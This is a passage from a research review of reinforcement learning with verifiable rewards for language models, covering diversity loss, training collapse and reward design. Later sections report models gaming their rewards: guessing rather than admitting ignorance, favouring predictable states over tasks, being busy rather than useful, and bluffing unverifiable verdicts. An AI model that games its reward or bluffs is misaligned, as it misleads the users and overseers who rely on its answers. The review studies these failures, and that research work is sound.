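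PCMD fell more in smaller models. Averaged over the tasks where a comparison was possible, it fell by about 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 51% to 65% in models with one and three billion. In the most extreme case, the smallest model initially produced an average of 7.99 different strings in eight responses to a Python problem. At a later stage of Dr. GRPO training, all five runs gave the same string eight times for every problem.

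To control for the changing set of problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new responses per problem on two of the tasks and compared only problems that the model had solved at least twice before training and at least twice after. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD in all 30 runs, across all three models and both tasks, so the fall was not caused by averaging over different problems.

Changing the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, did not bring the lost solutions back. At six temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0, the smallest model's PCMD after Dr. GRPO training never rose above 0.021 on the four tasks with enough correct answers to measure.

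### Concentration in commercial models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven models that companies offer online, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. On the third difficulty level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of its responses were correct, but eight responses to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Of all pairs of correct responses, 95.1% repeated a colouring. If the model had used the available colourings equally often, about 19% would have.

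Sampling many more responses helped little. With 512 responses per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.72 colourings at that level. On the Python task, it found 1.34 of roughly 355 solutions. Across all seven models, the effective number of solutions ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These results show concentration, but they cannot show that RLVR caused it, because the models were not measured before RLVR and each went through other training that could have had the same effect. The figures also depend on how the tester runs the model. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the method from the MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.87 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers at the second and third levels. Turning off explicit reasoning raised the PCMD of xAI's Grok 4.3 from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from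 0.226 to 0.145.

The "Think" branch of Olmo 3, an open model family, lost much of its variety before RLVR began. Olmo 3's developers publish a copy of the model after every training stage, which allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to track the loss. For 15 tasks, they drew 16 responses per prompt and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning. In the "Think" branch, which reasons at length, the developers first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by two other models. That stage removed 62% of the base model's variety. Training on pairs of better and worse responses removed another 4%, and RLVR added 4% back. Comparing only the first and last models could therefore lead someone to blame RLVR for the earlier loss.

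When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the resulting models kept 93% of its variety. However, their accuracy hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they answered between 49% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model. They therefore had little opportunity to narrow, which makes the result weaker evidence in RLVR's favour. In the "Instruct" branch, which answers without long reasoning, the RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems.

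Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct responses and found that 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of coding problems.

### Where in a response the narrowing happens

A model could lose a solution because it no longer starts down that route, or because it starts and then goes wrong. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two possibilities using Countdown. A program listed every valid solution to each puzzle and grouped the solutions by their first number and operator. For example, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 and both open with "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is then a product:

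chance of choosing the opening × chance of finishing correctly from there

They trained one three-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older algorithm with an extra network that GRPO doesn't use. They also tested public checkpoints of another model trained with GRPO.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of the PPO run | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
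| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, reinforcement learning first widened the range of solutions the model produced and then narrowed it. The share of solutions found fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275, but the final model still found slightly more solutions and solved more puzzles than the base model. Zhou and Li measured narrowing from step 50, when the format had become reliable, because the base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format.

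The share of solutions found fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, so the later fall did not come only from the model no longer solving hard puzzles.

Most of the change came at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the program and measured how probable each token was early and late in training. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats, making each about 90 times less likely. For the remaining tokens, the average fall was 0.28 nats, a factor of about 1.3. In the GRPO checkpoints, the corresponding falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

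Next, they began the response with a designated opening. The step-275 model then completed a solution with that opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without this help. Part of the increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose the opening. Comparing checkpoints that received the same help is more informative. With the opening supplied, the completion rate rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

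This was true even of openings that the model seemed to have stopped using. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 model completed a matching solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model, a difference within the margin of error.

This result is easier to get on Countdown, where only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the opening. In ordinary mathematics hundreds may follow, which leaves more chances for error. Zhou and Li therefore gave RLVR-trained models first calculations that the base model had used but the trained one had not. The trained models reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

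One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many are left this year. It can be solved by working backwards from the 110 remaining cookies or by setting up an equation. Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After RLVR, it did so in none of 64, and 53 set up the same equation. Both versions could solve the problem, so this is mode collapse with no loss of ability.

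Two other papers are consistent with the idea that a few choices are decisive. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the most likely first token of a response becomes steadily more likely during training, although the first token has little to do with correctness. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, in several settings, changing only 1% to 10% of the tokens in each response closed most or all of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained one.

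### Does a fall in pass@k mean lost ability?

Yue and colleagues concluded from the fall in pass@k at large k that RLVR makes existing solutions more reliable but does not add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that a policy that learns only from its own rollouts cannot reinforce a solution it never produces. In the paper's experiments, training put more correct answers out of the model's reach than it brought within reach.

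Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute the conclusion. Their argument starts from how much a problem can still contribute to the score. If the model solves it with probability p per attempt, a small increase in p raises its pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, the rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one rollout out of eight, further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. That training can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions, which may leave the model unable to solve other problems. Yuan and colleagues call such updates overtraining, and by their count most updates are of this kind from the first pass over the data. One would then expect pass@256 to fall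 overall even if the model had also learned to solve some new problems.

The calculation overstates the case by assuming that a problem solved once in eight attempts has p = 1/8. A problem with p = 0.002 will sometimes be solved once in eight attempts too, and its pass@256 is only 0.40. Yuan and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a second calculation, which averages over the values of p that could have produced the result. A problem with one success then has about a thirtieth of the remaining value of a problem with none, which is still a large enough difference to support the argument.

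Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Accuracy on new problems from the same source levelled off at about 72% after the fifth pass. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model kept narrowing with almost no gain in accuracy. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% in that period, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

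Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems on three benchmarks to see whether training added new ability. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

The tracking data are good evidence of loss but only weak evidence of gain. A problem with a small, unchanged chance of success can be solved in one set of attempts and not the other by luck. Yuan and colleagues provide a test for this. If an unchanged problem has five successes across the two sets of 256 attempts, all five will fall in the later set about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 gains rest on five or more correct answers, and about a hundred unchanged problems of this kind would be enough to produce three such gains by chance. In contrast, 32 of the losses involve problems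 that the base model had solved at least five times. It would take more than a thousand such problems to produce that many losses by chance, and the three benchmarks contain only 976 problems in total.

A second experiment better supports the claim that training adds new ability. Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but here each wrong answer received a reward of −1, so training shifted probability from the sampled mistakes to other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

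They turned this into a method that gives two thirds of the training weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and ignores those with four or more. Its pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks they tried. The largest improvement was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three of its 30 problems. They trained with each method only once.

Part of the disagreement is about what "unable to solve" means. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training raises that chance to one in fifty, the model will almost always succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues could say that training made an existing solution more likely, while Yuan and colleagues could say that it made a new problem solvable. Pass@256 results cannot show which description is better, and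 the difference has no practical effect for a user limited to a few hundred attempts.

The losses are ambiguous in the same way. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, the model lost 33 puzzles between steps 50 and 275 and did not recover any of them even with 2,048 attempts each, so by the pass@k measure it could no longer solve them. But the model could still do the arithmetic, although it had almost stopped starting correctly. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it completed a matching solution 17.6% of the time. Insertions without an opening never produced those solutions, though they led to some valid solution in 11.7% of attempts.

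There is also evidence that longer or broader training extends what a model can solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for an unusually long time on a varied mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model beat its base model over a wide range of k, including on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

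Zhou and Li found a similar pattern when they compared finished models. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 raised pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828, and the entropy of the first calculation fell by only about 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B, where RLVR directly followed the base model, pass@64 barely changed (0.754 to 0.760) and the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. The two families differ in data, earlier training and algorithm, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference. The results do show that RLVR does not always lower pass@k, at least up to 64 attempts.

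The training objective also affects how far pass@32 falls. In tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 0.875 to 0.767, while MaxRL lowered it only to 0.850.

### When narrowing matters

Stopping training early to protect variety can leave a user who takes the model's first answer worse off. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on a science and mathematics benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

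Variety helps when someone combines or chooses among several answers, commonly by keeping the most frequent one. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting among 16 answers improved the more varied model by 15% and the less varied one by 7%.

Having several solutions also helps when one option is later ruled out. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing an option, such as a colour in a graph problem, after a model had answered. Models trained with a method that replays stored solutions had kept more alternatives than ordinarily trained models. Given four correct answers from each model, the replay-trained models still had a usable colouring about 20 percentage points more often. On MathIR, where both kinds of model nearly always used one solution, the advantage was 0.1 percentage points.

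People can defend different answers to a moral question, so it might seem that models would learn moral reasoning better with an algorithm that preserves variety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* by training two models on moral dilemmas with five algorithms. The reward came from a small judge model, which scored each response against a list of weighted criteria. Four of the algorithms maximise the reward. The fifth, FlowRL, is meant to give each response a probability that reflects its reward, so that the model keeps producing several good responses.

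Qwen2.5-7B's score for a single response on everyday dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67 with DAPO, a reward-maximising method, and to 0.60 with FlowRL, which is designed to preserve diversity. DAPO also scored highest with the other model and on a second test, which asks for reasoning within a given ethical theory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tasks do not inherently need algorithms that preserve diversity.

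The conclusion depends heavily on DAPO's scores. GRPO and PPO also maximise reward, and both scored below FlowRL in all four combinations of model and test. DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways, including which groups of rollouts it discards, so its lead may have little to do with diversity. The results do show that preserving variety is not necessary for a high score on this benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation. When they plotted high-scoring responses to six example problems by meaning, the moral responses clustered more tightly than the mathematical ones. The scoring method may contribute. If the criteria reward considering everyone affected and weighing each option, one thorough answer can satisfy nearly all of them, and a second answer with a different verdict adds nothing to the score.

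The scores also measure the quality of individual responses, not the range of views a model offers. That range matters more when many people ask one model the same contested question. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think branch lost 78% of the base model's variety. They attribute the loss to the branch imitating only two other models.

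## When does training break down altogether?

Most of the models in the previous section became narrower while their accuracy held or rose. In other runs, accuracy suddenly fell to almost nothing, or the output shrank to a few useless tokens. One proposed cause is that the policy puts too much probability on too few outputs. Another is that nearly every attempt at the task fails, so training depends on rare successes or on any other reward in the mix. Experiments support the second explanation better.

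### Accuracy cliffs late in training

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained two Qwen models and a Phi model, each with roughly four to seven billion parameters. They compared five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (which clips changes to whole responses instead of single tokens), GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a penalty based on a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. Under every recipe, accuracy on problems from the 2026 AIME rose at first but eventually fell abruptly. Before the fall, Qwen3-4B's reported accuracy had risen from 13.3% to between 40.0% and 43.3%.

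A collapsed model can still write fluent mathematics. In one example, the task was to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. The collapsed model used the right formula and multiplied everything out correctly, reaching 273375/703125, but then simplified this to 9/25 instead of 243/625. The correct answer is easy to reach by keeping the numbers as powers of 3 and 5 and cancelling. A model that always multiplies out will do badly wherever that method is error-prone, so narrowing to one method could plausibly reduce accuracy. But this is a single response, and it doesn't explain why accuracy would fall suddenly.

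### Does accuracy need several strategies?

Huang and colleagues explain the cliffs with a theory about "strategies". They group responses by how training affects them, not by their content. For each response i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the change to the model's parameters that makes the response more probable fastest. Training on response j, with advantage A_j and learning rate η, changes the log-probability of response i by about

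η × A_j × (U_i · U_j)

Reinforcing one response also strengthens the other if the product U_i · U_j is positive, and weakens it if the product is negative. Two responses belong to the same strategy if their product is positive and they react almost identically to updates on all the other responses examined. On a set of competition problems, correct solutions strengthened each other much more when they used the same method than when they used different ones. Strategies defined this way therefore roughly match what a person would call methods.

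The theory has two main theorems. According to the first, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will very probably concentrate almost all the probability for a given problem on one strategy. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set of N problems:

minimum number = c × m × N^(accuracy − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had before training, c is a constant that depends on how rare the rarest strategy was, and γ is the chance that a response to one problem contains the right answer to another. Huang and colleagues conclude that training uses up strategies that accuracy depends on, so accuracy must eventually fall.

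The proof assumes plain gradient descent with one update per batch, and training and test problems from the same source. It also assumes long responses and a very small learning rate, which fits the experiments. The more important assumptions are that no two strategies have exactly the same average advantage, and that the way responses influence one another stays nearly constant while the policy concentrates. The first of these rules out the simplest case, in which two methods both always succeed.

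Even under these assumptions, the two theorems do not clearly conflict. Suppose a test set has 30 problems, each with four equally likely strategies at the start, and the model's accuracy is 43.3%. If γ is negligible, the formula requires about six usable strategies. The proof counts strategies for different problems separately, so a policy with only one strategy left per problem still has 30 in total.

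The derivation of the minimum also assumes that the policy has barely moved from its starting point, whereas under the first theorem it moves almost entirely to one strategy within the same period. Huang and colleagues take this contradiction as proof that accuracy cannot hold, but it could equally mean that one of the approximations fails. They checked the minimum on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them satisfied it. It would be more informative to test whether a model drops below the minimum when its accuracy crashes.

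The experimental findings do not depend on the proof. The cliffs occurred under several training recipes, and Huang and colleagues report that distinct strategies became harder to elicit with prompts. Mesh Learning, their method for keeping several strategies in use, avoided the cliffs, which suggests that concentration contributes to them.

Concentration alone is probably not enough, however. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, did not follow the pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its four shared answer options, which make γ close to 1 and the minimum meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct but repetitive graph colourings are another reason to doubt that concentration is enough, although colourings are answers, not strategies in this technical sense.

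### A warning index

Because tracking strategies during training is impractical, Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For each rollout, the software calculates v, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's output logits instead of its parameters. For a group of G rollouts, the index is

|v_1 + … + v_G|² / (|v_1|² + … + |v_G|²)

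With 16 rollouts, the index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 16 if they are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in two Qwen models before RLVR. If the 16 gradients have equal lengths, an index of 1.013 means an average cosine of about 0.0009 between them, so very slight alignment triggers the alarm.

In GRPO training, the index crossed this threshold early, before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. An early warning leaves time to intervene, but it is little help in predicting when accuracy will fall. Stopping at the first crossing could also mean losing much of the improvement that further training would bring.

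The timing of collapse is also hard to compare between methods, because a run may collapse later only as a result of learning more slowly. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a study of reusing old rollouts, therefore compares runs at the same training score instead of the same step.

### When almost every attempt fails

A run can also break down without a long period of success. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A 14-billion-parameter model issued commands in a sealed environment and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Verma trained all the model's parameters with plain GRPO on about 280 bugs, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Within 30 steps, policy entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and responses shrank to about four tokens, but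 the job kept running without an error.

The model rarely fixed a bug, so in most groups every attempt failed. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the threshold at 8.3%, the success rate below which more than half of groups of eight provide no training signal.

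When every output in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so these groups cannot by themselves push the policy towards four-token outputs. A four-token failure and a thousand-token failure both score 0, so the reward does not support Verma's suggestion that short outputs were a safe retreat from an impossible task.

Verma's other explanation, the rarity of successes, is more plausible. A lone success in a group gets a large advantage, so the update strongly reinforces whatever tokens that rollout contained, and few other groups provide a signal to balance it. Verma adds that standard clipping does not counteract the fall in entropy. No experiment on this run separated these causes.

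Low entropy can then make the shortage of signal worse. *SFT Overtraining* describes a cycle in which a narrow policy produces nearly identical rollouts, which all fail together and leave nothing to learn from. Models that had imitated worked examples for longer began reinforcement learning with less entropy, with 0.120 nats after 5.8 passes through the examples compared with 0.227 after one. GRPO widened the gap from a factor of 4.3 at step 10 to 12.3 at step 400, by the paper's measure of entropy during training.

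Verma made five more attempts at the SWE-bench run. The second version avoided collapse by adding a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, a rule that limits updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. The fifth version collapsed again at about step 20. The sixth was stable for 146 steps but learned almost nothing. Its average reward slipped from 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Verma recommends changing one thing at a time, but several versions changed more than one, so it is impossible to tell from these runs which change brought stability.

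From the fourth version on, Verma also gave partial rewards for activity such as running commands and editing files. These rewards ended the all-zero groups and produced the first stable reward signal, but they also trained the model to be active whether or not its activity helped fix the bug.

### When a second reward takes over

A controlled experiment shows how much damage an extra reward can do. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location or whether a container was open. A program checked the prediction, and the model received 0.1 times the change in its score since the previous step. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 points per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

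This tiny reward came to dominate the training. A model with 4 billion parameters reached a 34.4% success rate at training step 25, then declined, and from step 85 it completed no tasks at all. Its predictions were 100% accurate, and its attempts ran to the 50-step limit. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters ended in the same state. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room, where everything is predictable.

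The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08:

| Prediction reward | Advantage if all four fail | Advantage if all four fail and prediction rewards are ten times smaller | Advantage if only the first attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.73 |
| 0.04 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 0.06 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
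| 0.08 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.57 |

The prediction rewards barely matter when one attempt succeeds, but when all four fail, they are the only difference between the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to the usual size. Making the prediction rewards smaller does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Wang confirmed this in three runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which all ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The cancellation holds only while prediction rewards outweigh other differences, such as penalties for invalid commands. The more the model favours predictable situations, the fewer tasks it completes, which makes all-failed groups more common and strengthens the effect.

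Wang then removed one component at a time. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, and the four-billion-parameter model finished with a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding all-failed groups also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%. The prediction reward brought no benefit, since a model trained with neither the reward nor the division reached 52.6%.

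These changes worked only as prevention. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero at all 11 later checkpoints. Entropy rose again after collapse in models of all three sizes, so entropy alone could make a collapsed run look healthy. A better rule gave a warning when entropy had fallen, prediction accuracy was at least 95%, and attempts lasted at least 95% of the step limit. In runs that Wang had not used to set the thresholds, this rule caught all three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

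Other added terms have caused similar failures. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026), a small model controlled a drone and received a penalty for jerky movement. It ended up issuing a zero command every time, so the drone neither moved nor resisted the wind. Removing either the jerkiness penalty or the KL penalty prevented this collapse, but the model did not learn the task in either case.

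*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that penalties for long responses often lead to a sudden drop in both length and accuracy. The arithmetic in the table can also produce this drop, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest advantage.

A second reward can therefore provide a signal to a run that has none, as Verma's partial rewards did, or steer the run away from the task. Which of these happens depends partly on what still distinguishes one failed attempt from another.

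### Training without an outside check

Papers on "label-free" RLVR describe a failure that looks similar but has a different cause. In label-free training, the model answers each problem several times, and the reward goes to the answers that match the majority rather than those that match a known solution. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how accuracy often improves at first and then falls while the reward approaches its maximum. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

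Majority voting can make a model confidently wrong on individual problems. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins a vote of three about 65% of the time, so training usually reinforces the error. This doesn't explain why all problems end up with the same answer. It also doesn't explain why He and colleagues, cited by Ding, found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

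Ding's explanation is that some parameters shift the answers to all problems together, for example by favouring a particular number. These shared parameters receive a push from every problem, while a parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's share. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. In a simplified model, the critical number of problems is approximately

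ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when λ² × G times the number of problems exceeded about 2.6. If each problem's favourite answer starts at 62% and λ is 0.1, that happens at about 500 problems. Halving λ raises the number to about 2,000.

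Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

An external verifier removes the incentive for this failure. A model that answers 7 to every problem is then rewarded only where 7 is correct, so its average reward falls along with its accuracy. Under majority voting, the same model gets full reward on every problem because all its answers agree. Every GRPO advantage is then zero, so the reward no longer changes the model. The training log would show a perfect score, and only a test with known answers would reveal the problem.

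## What happens to behaviour that the check does not score?

A model that has stopped answering "I don't know" may score higher than before on a test with known answers. This damage is therefore easier to miss than a collapse in accuracy, which the same test would reveal.

A check on the final answer does not score most of what a reader might value in a response, including candour about uncertainty, readable reasoning and a pleasant manner. If a quality has no effect on the reward, training does nothing to preserve it, and it may change by chance or as a side effect of something else. This is mostly true of readable reasoning, since a correct answer scores 1 however garbled the working is. Training also works against qualities that lower the reward, such as admitting ignorance, because every "I don't know" replaces a guess that might have been right.

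### Why guessing pays

If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

If four rollouts in a GRPO group of eight abstain, three guess wrongly and one guesses right, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A wrong guess is therefore discouraged as much as an abstention, but the advantages of the four guesses add up to about +1.5 and those of the four abstentions to about −1.5. If no guess is right, the group has no effect. Training therefore directly discourages abstaining only on questions the model sometimes gets right, and abstaining becomes less common on other questions only if the change carries over to them.

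Now subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. Guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

For example, before training, the quiz model from the first section said it didn't know the answer to 300 questions. After training, it answered them all, getting 40 (13%) right and 260 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which guessing pays | Quiz score before training | Quiz score after training |
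|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 480 | 494 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 450 | 425 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 80 |

With any penalty above about 0.15, the original, more candid model would have scored higher. But this calculation assumes that the model can identify which of its guesses are likely to be right.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much less often models abstain from answering unanswerable problems after such training. They started from about 40,000 competition problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The edit removed "starting with 1". In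 the paper's illustration of ordinary training, the model assumes that there were 18 integers and answers 37. That answer fits, but so does 21, if the integers ran from 18 to 52.

Song and colleagues used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every question came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know. When the models were trained only on answerable problems, all four refused less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The largest falls exceeded 80%. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, only one of the 12 refusal rates after training was above 10%.

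The training was then repeated with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows results from training without and with the unanswerable problems. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, and AMC23 is a set of ordinary competition problems.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
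| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The remedy worked for the three larger models. The smallest barely changed on UMWP, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% only when the mix contained 30% unanswerable problems.

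AMC23 has only 40 problems, but the reward gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and the model cannot tell which. Refusing then earns an average reward of u, while answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing is better whenever p is below u/(1 − u), which is 11% when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and 43% when 30% are. When half are unanswerable, such a model can do no better than to refuse everything. Average accuracy on answerable problems did fall when half the training problems were unanswerable, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Both models still answered many problems correctly, so they had learned to tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

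The SelfAware results do not establish Song and colleagues' interpretation that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge outside mathematics. All the answerable tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing points on the other tests. The training data were also imperfect, since a manual check of 300 edited problems found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed.

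### When does training teach a model to bluff?

Rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems requires knowing which problems are unanswerable. A check can often confirm one verdict but not its opposite. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that reviews Python functions. If the model answers BUGGY and gives an input on which the function fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm CORRECT, because the function might fail on some other input. Rewarding CORRECT whenever the tests find no fault therefore also rewards the model for bluffing when a function has a bug that the tests miss.

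Let b be the reward for CORRECT, r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the model's chance of producing one when it tries. On a buggy function the bluff earns b for certain, while the honest attempt earns pr on average. The basic prediction is that honesty survives training if

pr / b > 1

One of the code models started with p = 0.735. If both verdicts receive the same reward, the ratio is 0.735 and bluffing yields more reward than honesty. For honesty to match bluffing, the reward for the counterexample must be at least 1.36 times the reward for the other verdict.

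Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two settings used code, one used school mathematics, and four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They measured honesty as how often the model gave the honest verdict when it could have bluffed, and counted a run as collapsed if this rate ended at 20% or less. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

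When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. A check rewards only attempts that work, so training raises the success rate p, and the ratio may pass 1 before honest attempts become too rare to reinforce. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the check with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery's reward did not rise as the model improved. On the logic task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty dipped in all four runs with the check and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The success rate in the checked runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio to 1.06.

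This is good evidence that a real check matters for more than the average reward it gives. The exact threshold is less certain, because several estimates rest on one run on each side and the experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including the division would move the threshold to r = b for one of the logic models, which makes bluffing less attractive.

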